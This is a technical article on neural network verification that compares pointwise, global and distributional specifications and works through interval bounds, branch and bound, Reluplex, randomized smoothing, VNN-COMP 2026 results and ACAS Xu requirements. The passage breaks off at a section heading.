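# Pointwise, global and distributional quantification in neural network specifications

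## What a specification says and which inputs it covers

Neural network verification is the attempt to establish how a trained network behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Its vocabulary comes from program verification, in which engineers prove that software meets a written requirement. For a network, that requirement is called a specification, and it states precisely which outputs the network must give on which inputs. A specification may cover tiny variations on one photograph, every input the network could ever receive, or the inputs that a particular camera on a particular road tends to produce. Claims about these sets of inputs differ greatly in strength, and readers easily mistake one kind of result for another.

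A network is a function f that turns a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, n is 784. A classifier has one output per label and returns the label with the largest output. The network alternates weighted sums with a non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

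Nobody can write down what it means for a neural network to recognise cats correctly. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, therefore uses partial requirements, each made of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of his examples is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring every possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow (a speed of at most 60) while the aircraft itself is fast (at least 1,145). The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is the precondition and Ψ the postcondition. The verification problem is whether Ψ(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ(x). An input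 that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ is a counterexample, and the set of all counterexamples is called the failure set.

Every check has a property and a set of inputs it covers, called the claim's quantifier scope. The property can usually be written in one standard form. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds a final layer that subtracts each output from the output for the correct label, so that "the label is right" becomes f(x) ≥ 0. Once the property is fixed in this form, checks differ only in their scope.

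### Balls and distributions

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the four in common use: L0 counts the entries that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single entry. The norm ball B(x₀, ε) contains every input within distance ε of the centre x₀.

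The choice of norm strongly affects which changes a specification covers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 ball of radius 1 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by about 8 of their 255 brightness levels. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows all 784 pixels of a digit image to change by 0.1 at once, which is an L2 change of 2.8. Meng and colleagues warn that robustness within a negligible radius is weak evidence of real robustness, and that a very large radius includes images that deserve a different label.

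A probability distribution D over inputs assigns a probability to each region of the input space, and the failure probability is the probability that D assigns to the failure set. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) interprets this probability as a long-run frequency, the share of failures in an endless sequence of independent draws from D. D may be an explicit formula or the unknown output of a real process that testers can only sample. It may also cover only part of the input space. Zhao mainly studies the share of failures among random perturbations inside a single ball.

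### The forms a claim can take

A pointwise claim covers every input near one given input:

f(x′) ≥ 0 for all x′ in B(x₀, ε).

When the property is "same label as x₀", the specification is called local robustness, and most verification tools target it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider it too strong because a failure at some very unlikely x′ may not matter outside malicious settings, and too weak because it guarantees nothing about robustness at inputs other than the chosen x₀.

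A global claim covers the whole input domain X:

f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in X.

X is whatever region the specification declares to be its domain, often a box with a lower and upper limit for each input. Some global claims concern pairs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, want the controller of an adaptive cruise control to respond similarly to similar situations wherever they arise, and they write this as

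|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

This is a hyperproperty, a property that relates two or more runs of the network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that in the pointwise case the label at x₀ is already known, so one run on x′ shows whether x′ is a counterexample, while a counterexample to this hyperproperty must be a pair of inputs.

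The pair claim limits how far the output moves because the more obvious requirement, equal labels for all close pairs, cannot be met. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) notes that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Two neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of the boundary get different labels however good the classifier is.

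A distributional claim tolerates a stated share of failures:

P[f(x) < 0] ≤ p, where x comes from D.

Mangal and colleagues argue for probabilistic specifications when no adversary is present, since real inputs come from some distribution and rare failures may be acceptable. Their specification requires that, given that two random inputs are close, the outputs are proportionately close with probability at least 1 − p.

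A nested claim puts a pointwise claim inside a distributional one:

P[some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) < 0] ≤ p, where x comes from D.

Here an input counts as a failure if anything in its ball fails. The motivation is that, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, network designers rarely care about one ball and would ideally like to know about all the relevant ones. The nested probability is also called adversarial risk, because it is the error rate against an opponent who sees each input and may move it by up to ε.

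The last form asks for the distributional bound under many distributions at once:

P[f(x) < 0] ≤ p, where x comes from D′, for every D′ near D.

The set of permitted D′ is called the ambiguity set, and defining it requires a distance between distributions. One option is the family of Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability mass must move to turn D into D′. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance moved, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible maximum distance moved.

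### A network that fails on a millionth of its inputs

A network with one input, three ReLUs and one output is enough to pull these claims apart. On the domain [0, 1], let

h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.700001) + ReLU(x − 0.700002)

f(x) = 1 − 2,000,000·h(x)

and let the property be f(x) ≥ 0. Below 0.7 all three ReLUs are off and h is 0. From 0.7 to 0.700001 only the first is on, and h climbs to 0.000001. Then the second switches on with weight −2 and h descends again, reaching 0 at 0.700002. From there the third cancels the other two exactly. So h is a tiny tent, and f equals 1 everywhere except over the tent, where it plunges to −1 and comes back. It is negative when h exceeds 0.0000005, which happens strictly between 0.7000005 and 0.7000015. The failure set is an interval of width 10⁻⁶.

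| Claim about f | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pointwise: f ≥ 0 throughout B(0.3, 0.1) | True |
| Pointwise: f ≥ 0 throughout B(0.7, 0.1) | False |
| Global: f ≥ 0 throughout [0, 1] | False |
| Distributional: failure probability at most p, D uniform on [0, 1] | True when p is at least 0.000001 |
| Nested: at most a share p of balls of radius 0.1 contain a failure, D uniform | True when p is at least 0.200001 |
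| Every D′ within ∞-Wasserstein distance 0.1 of uniform: failure probability at most p | True when p is at least 0.200001 |

The nested figure is much larger than the distributional one because a single bad point causes the ball around every centre within 0.1 of it to fail. The affected centres run from 0.6000005 to 0.8000015.

### Which claims imply which

If a global claim is true, the pointwise and distributional claims with the same postcondition also hold on its domain. If no input in X fails, then no ball inside X contains a failure, and the failure probability is zero under every distribution on X. A global bound on how far the outputs move gives the same bound in each ball, but it does not by itself guarantee that the label is constant there.

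A pointwise result implies very little about the global property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a result at one point need not hold at unchecked points, and their own experiment gives an example. They tested five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, checking whether the confidence given to any label could change by 0.01 or more within a radius of 0.018. The network passed at three of the inputs and failed at two.

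The tent shows why adding more checks does not help in general. For any position a and any width w, the function

1 − (2/w)·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

is 1 outside the interval from a to a + 2w and negative on a stretch of width w within it. Suppose a finite list of pointwise claims leaves some gap in the domain. A tent that fits in the gap satisfies every claim on the list and violates the global one. Suppose instead the list contains distributional claims, each with some p above zero. Put the tent at a spot where none of the distributions has a lump of probability on a single point, and shrink w until its probability falls below every p. Again the whole list is true and the global claim false.

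Pointwise checks do add up to a global one when their balls leave no gap, which is why the claim holds only "in general". Five balls of radius 0.1, centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover [0, 1], and checking the one at 0.7 would detect the tent. Katz and colleagues propose something similar for their global property, splitting the domain into parts and checking each on its own machine. If the property concerns pairs of inputs, the parts must overlap, because otherwise no check covers a close pair that straddles a border. But covering the domain quickly becomes impossible as the number of input dimensions grows. Covering the space of 784-pixel images with L∞ balls of radius 0.1 would take 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

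A failure probability of exactly zero also rules out failures everywhere, provided f is continuous and D gives positive probability to every region. This is because a continuous function that is negative at one point is negative on a small region around it. In low dimensions, a nested claim can also rule out all failures. For example, under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], any failing point lies in at least a tenth of the balls of radius 0.1, so a nested claim with p below 0.1 means there are no failing points. In 784 dimensions the corresponding threshold is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, which is too small for any test to establish.

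Pointwise and distributional claims barely constrain each other. The true claim about B(0.3, 0.1) covers a fifth of the uniform distribution, so it implies only that the failure probability is at most 0.8. Similarly, the failure probability of one in a million does not determine which balls are safe.

A nested claim implies the distributional claim with the same p, because every input lies in its own ball. A claim about every D′ near D implies the claim about D, because D is at distance zero from itself. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that the nested claim is equivalent to one version of the ambiguity-set claim. The worst failure probability over all D′ within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of D equals the probability that an input drawn from D lies within ε of the failure set. In the example, if probability mass can move at most 0.1, the failure probability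 is highest when all the mass within 0.1 of the bad interval moves into it. This is exactly the mass on inputs whose balls contain a failure.

Limiting the average distance that probability mass moves, instead of the maximum, enlarges the ambiguity set, because a little mass can then move far as long as most of it stays put. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that the worst case under the other Wasserstein distances is at least as bad as the nested probability. For the tent, an average distance of 0.1 is enough to move about 63% of the uniform distribution into the failure interval, compared with 20% when no mass can move more than 0.1.

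A nested claim still gives some protection against these larger sets. If probability mass moves an average distance of μ, at most a share μ/R of it can move further than R, so the failure probability under D′ is at most the nested probability for radius R plus μ/R. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves this bound, in which R can be tuned. With μ = 0.001 and R = 0.02, the tent's failure probability under any such D′ is at most 0.040001 + 0.05, or about 9%. The true worst case is about 6.3%.

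### Proof, confidence and the choice of method

The scope of a claim is separate from how it is verified. A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network and a claim and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares a false claim true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim in its class. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call a verifier complete if it always produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

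Incomplete methods can raise false alarms. Interval arithmetic, about the simplest sound method, carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation but doesn't track how the quantities depend on one another. On the ball from 0.2 to 0.4, it proves f ≥ 0 because every ReLU is off. On the ball from 0.8 to 0.9, where f is constantly 1, it treats the three active ReLUs as if they varied independently and shows only that f lies between −399,999 and 400,001. It therefore can't prove f ≥ 0 there, even though the property is true.

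An unsound verifier can miss violations, which is worse. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples becomes a complete verifier if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, since a true property has no counterexamples to find. But it also accepts some false properties. For example, a search that evaluates f at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 gets the value 1 each time and finds no counterexample. Following the slope downhill from these points doesn't help, because f is flat everywhere outside the tent.

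Statistical verification uses random samples instead of a proof, so its verdict comes with a stated chance of being wrong. Readers often confuse this chance with the probability in the specification itself. In "the failure probability is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence", the 0.001 refers to inputs, while the 99% describes the testing procedure. If testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, at most about one repetition in a hundred would produce a false bound. Boetius and colleagues call algorithms with this weaker guarantee "probably sound".

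Proofs and samples can each provide evidence about both "for all" claims and failure probabilities. For example, the calculation above proved that the tent fails with probability 10⁻⁶ under the uniform distribution, and the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on failure probabilities for larger networks. Such proofs require an explicitly specified input distribution.

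Sampling, conversely, can support a claim about every point of a ball. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier into a smoothed one that returns, at x, the label the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. They prove that if this label is far enough ahead of the others, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same everywhere within a certain L2 radius of x. Nobody can compute that lead exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from random samples. The result is a pointwise claim about the smoothed classifier, not the original, that covers every perturbation within the radius and holds with high confidence. Zhao gives the same technique as an example of using random perturbations to support a worst-case claim.

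Even a proof covers only the object it describes. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues examined treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' behaviour.

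## Proving a property in a ball around one input

Local robustness is the claim that a classifier gives every input in a ball the same label as the centre. The margin between the centre's label and another label is the score of the first minus the score of the second. The claim holds if this margin is above zero throughout the ball for every other label.

Verification is therefore a minimisation problem. Let f be the margin and f* its smallest value in the ball. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) bounds f* from below and above. If the computed lower bound is zero or more, the property holds. The value of f at any input in the ball is an upper bound on f*, so if f is negative at some input, the property fails and that input is a counterexample. If neither bound decides the question, the verifier has to improve one of them.

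### A check worked through by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The centre is (0, 0), where f is 2.5. The L∞ ball has radius 1, so each input coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. The claim is that f ≥ 0 throughout the ball.

The verifier starts by negating the claim. It looks for numbers that satisfy all of the following at once:

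−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

r₁ = max(0, z₁), r₂ = max(0, z₂)

2.5 − r₁ − r₂ < 0

Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the claim is true. Every line is linear except the third, where each ReLU has only two cases, both linear. When the neuron is on, r = z, and when it is off, r = 0.

Many tools try a quick attack before attempting a proof, usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers f and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Here the lowest value an attack can find is 0.5, for example at (1, 1), where r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 0. That is not negative, so there is no counterexample yet.

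Interval arithmetic bounds z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2, so r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and 2, and f lies between −1.5 and 2.5. The lower bound on f is too weak to prove the property. It assumes that r₁ and r₂ can both reach their worst-case value of 2 at the same input, which is impossible because r₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and r₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. A neuron is unstable if its input z can be either negative or positive within the ball, say anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0. Over that range, the ReLU lies below the straight line joining its two endpoints:

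ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It also lies above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Stable neurons need no such approximation because they are already linear. In the example the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons, so

f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The x₂ terms have cancelled, and the bound has risen from −1.5 to −0.5. In a deeper network, the CROWN method repeats this substitution layer by layer from the output back to the input, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron by the sign of its coefficient. A later version, α-CROWN, also tunes the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

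Interval bounds tend to get looser with depth. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Interval arithmetic puts its output between −56 and 32, while the exact range is −33 to 18.89.

A bound of −0.5 still leaves the claim undecided, so the verifier uses a procedure called branch and bound. It chooses an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each. The verifier then computes new bounds, drops every subproblem it can prove and splits the rest again.

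| Subproblem | Lower bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | Split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −0.5 | Split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Proved |

When z₁ is off, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is at most 2, so f is at least 0.5 whether or not the second neuron is on. When both neurons are on, f is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5. When only the first is on, f is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, whose minimum is also 0.5. The three proved subproblems cover the whole ball, so the claim is true and f* is exactly 0.5, the value the attack found.

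If the constant had been 1.8 instead of 2.5, the attack would have found f(1, 1) = −0.2, which would have disproved the claim and ended the check. A negative lower bound never disproves a claim, since a network with no counterexample can still have one, as the bound of −0.5 showed.

Verifiers can also split the ball into smaller boxes. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, prefer to split neurons when the network has many inputs, because halving the range of one pixel out of thousands barely changes the bounds.

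### Reluplex and the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays splitting neurons into cases. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It keeps a current value for every variable, allows values that violate some ReLU equations, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Albarghouthi calls this delay the key idea, because a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice from the start may consider every combination. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, though without prioritizing any subproblem.

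The two-neuron example had four on/off combinations, and pruning reduced them to three subproblems. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

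Verification is in NP because an on/off setting for every neuron reduces the search for a counterexample to a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve in polynomial time. For the other half, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete. A convenient choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, and give that clause the neuron

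ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, it outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To rule out values in between, add for each variable x the term

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive elsewhere in the range. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. The inputs range over a cube, which is an L∞ ball of radius 0.5, so the problem is already hard for a network with one hidden layer and a single ball.

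Therefore, unless P = NP, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network and property. The theorem does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, nor does it give a network size at which verification becomes hard. It also does not limit incomplete methods, such as interval and linear bounds, which run in polynomial time but sometimes return "unknown".

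Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a branch-and-bound proof requires checking every subproblem, and there may be exponentially many.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, each translated into a network much as above. Four verifiers solved all 100, which shows that typical cases can be far easier than the worst case.

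The experiments in *Reluplex* support the same conclusion. Katz and colleagues studied 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds fixed all the others as on or off. Reluplex proved the requirement about distant, slow intruders for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances built from these 45 networks and ten properties within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The fastest tools needed about two seconds for many of them.

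### What current tools can solve

The competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and its organisers now run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won VNN-COMP in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 instances solved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, when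 the main track had 16 benchmarks instead of 24.

The overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, as these results from the 2026 report show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 labels) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
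| TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs, 200 labels) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGGNet16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network in the competition, but there were only 18, and some let just one pixel vary. When little of the input can change, most neurons stay either on or off throughout the ball and need no splitting. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain functions more complicated than ReLUs. They are hard even though the benchmark's proposers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification possible, and each pixel value may change by only 1/255.

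The choice of instances also affects the scores. For the transformer and photograph benchmarks, the proposers removed instances that basic linear bounds could already prove, so the solved shares understate how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image. Another benchmark deliberately includes hard cases. Its proposer trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, including 14% of the runs for one network. The competition used 60 of these instances, weighted towards the slow ones, and the best tool solved 38. De Palma and colleagues note that time limits leave even complete verifiers incomplete in practice, so a timeout should count as "unknown", not as evidence of a failure.

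Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if the counterexample is valid. A verifier's false claim that a property holds can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

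The transformer benchmark is an especially weak test of soundness because its proposers removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool called ACT answered "true" on all 200 transformer instances but solved only 49 of the 200 on CIFAR-100, so its transformer results are weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. Two other benchmarks address the problem directly. One uses 3-SAT networks whose correct answers the organisers know in advance, and the other uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

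### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing reaches a pointwise guarantee without analysing the network's neurons at all. The smoothed classifier returns the original's most common label under Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is σ. Suppose that label has probability at least p_A at x, and every other label has probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every point within L2 distance

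R = σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases R to 1.16.

With two labels the argument is short. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Nothing is known about the original classifier except that it gives label A to at least a share p_A of the cloud around x, so the proof has to allow for the least favourable classifier with that share. That classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the cloud moves straight towards the region labelled B. After the move, label A's share is

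Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a move of length 0.5 lowers the share to 0.61, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to one half. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can improve this radius using the two probabilities alone, because for any longer move some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer.

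The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier because the argument uses only the fraction of noisy copies of x that the original network assigns to each class. A small region where the original network fails hardly affects those fractions, even if the region contains x itself. The tent network from the previous section is an extreme case. It fails at x = 0.700001, where it outputs −1. But with σ = 0.1, at most four in a million noisy copies of x land in the failure interval, so the smoothed version of "is f ≥ 0?" is correctly certified to return "yes" everywhere within about 0.45 of x.

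Cohen and colleagues have to estimate p_A from samples. In their main experiments, they use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The tester generates these samples from a known Gaussian distribution centred on x, rather than drawing them from an unknown population of future inputs. The theorem then turns the estimate of one probability at x into a claim about every point in the ball.

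The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, which caps R at about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million samples, all with the same label. A larger σ gives larger radii, but the noise hides more of the image and accuracy falls.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but a deployed system also has to estimate that classifier's answer from samples, usually far fewer than certification uses. It abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified ball cannot change the smoothed classifier's label, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system usually abstains.

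In return, smoothing scales well. It treats the network as a black box, so its architecture doesn't matter, and in 2019 it was the only certification method that worked on full-resolution ImageNet. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

Random samples can also support weaker conclusions. Marzari and colleagues sample inputs from the ball to estimate each neuron's range, then compute linear bounds from the estimates. The estimated ranges are tighter than guaranteed ones, so the method can settle instances on which exact verifiers time out. But a rare input may push a neuron outside its estimated range, so they attach a confidence level to the verdict, which is at least 99% in their experiments.

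### What a certificate establishes

A proof of local robustness shows that the network gives every point in one ball the same label. With smoothing, the same holds for the smoothed classifier, up to the stated chance of error. The label may still be wrong in both cases. For example, a network that labels every image "7" is locally robust at every input and every radius. A verifier can check for the correct label instead of the network's own, but then a person has to supply that label and judge whether it applies to the whole ball.

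The certificate also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. If a sharp black-and-white digit moves one pixel to the right, some pixels along its edges switch between black and white. The L∞ change is 1, far outside a ball of radius 0.1, although the digit looks the same to a reader. A sticker on a road sign also falls outside such a ball, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Meng and colleagues point out that a proof of robustness against one such pattern does not carry over to another of similar size.

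Some of the competition's benchmarks try to specify more meaningful changes. One covers camera movements in a room of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 of a degree, by giving each pixel the range of values it takes as the camera moves. Another places a generative network in front of a digit classifier, so that a ball in the generator's input space corresponds to a range of slanted versions of a digit. Six tools solved all of this benchmark's 72 instances, but each proof covers only the slanted digits that the generator can produce.

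A third benchmark represents sentences as lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The two best tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample isn't necessarily a sentence that the classifier gets wrong. A proof covers only the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

Finally, a certificate says nothing about inputs outside its ball, and in high dimensions that is almost all of them. A common choice in research on small colour images is an L∞ ball of radius 8/255. A 32-by-32-pixel image has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. If each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ball is a cube with sides of 16/255, and the share of the unit cube that it fills is

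(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

Certifying all 10,000 images in a test set would raise the share to no more than about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰. The share is this small almost entirely because the inputs have so many dimensions. With the five inputs of the aircraft networks, a ball of the same radius fills about a millionth of the cube, and about a million such balls would cover the cube.

One reply is that nobody intends the ball to cover the whole unit cube, most of which consists of images that look like static and that few users care about. Cohen and colleagues motivate certification with an attacker who starts from a correctly classified image and makes a change too small for a person to see. The relevant inputs are then the images this attacker could produce, all of which lie in the ball by assumption. With 256 brightness levels per colour value, a ball of radius 8/255 contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰,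 different images. A single proof covers all of them, which are far too many to test individually.

The reply is a sound defence of the pointwise claim. But it makes the value of a certificate depend on whether real attackers keep their changes to the input within the chosen norm and radius, and no verifier can determine this. The volume calculation instead challenges the inference from proofs in a sample of balls to safety across the whole input space.

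## Proving a property over the whole input space

A global claim covers the entire input domain, so it doesn't require justifying a choice of balls around particular inputs. How hard it is to prove depends largely on how many inputs the network has and whether a single run is enough to expose a violation.

### Rules for an operating domain

The aircraft networks mentioned earlier belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either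 side. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for a neural network because its inputs are continuous, and a fault can lie between the tested ones. They wrote ten requirements, each covering a region of sensor values, and a single run of a network can reveal a violation of any of them. Two of the requirements forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they apply to, in about 8 hours and 3.5 hours. Another requirement says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks with a result, but the behaviour was acceptable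 and the fault was in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

These regions are much larger than the balls in most robustness proofs, but they still cover little of the domain. The requirements about distant, slow intruders allow any direction and heading, but restrict the distance to the top 8% of its range, the aircraft's own speed to the top 5% and the intruder's speed to the bottom 5%. That leaves about one five-thousandth of the operating domain.

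With only five inputs, it is possible to cover the whole input space. MathWorks' worked example *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides each input's range into 12 equal parts, giving 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes that fill the domain. Each box spans about 5,000 feet in distance, 30 degrees in each angle and about 100 feet per second in each speed. For one of the 45 networks, the software tries to prove that the advisory stays the same throughout each box. In 16 seconds, it proved this for 88,334 boxes, or 35.5% of the domain, and left the rest undecided. The advisory in every proved box was "clear of conflict".

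Smaller boxes would settle more of the domain, but halving their widths multiplies their number by 32. At the same speed per box, dividing each input's range into 24 parts would take about 9 minutes, 48 parts 4.6 hours, and 96 parts six days. Splitting only the undecided boxes takes less computation, and is branch and bound applied to the inputs. Such a grid is infeasible with hundreds of inputs.

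Some boxes remain undecided however small they get, because the boundary between two advisories runs through them and the advisory isn't constant there. A rule such as "never 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is directly ahead" avoids this because it permits boundaries between the other four advisories. If such a rule holds everywhere with some margin, a verifier can prove it using small enough boxes.

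### Why equal labels for all close pairs is too strong

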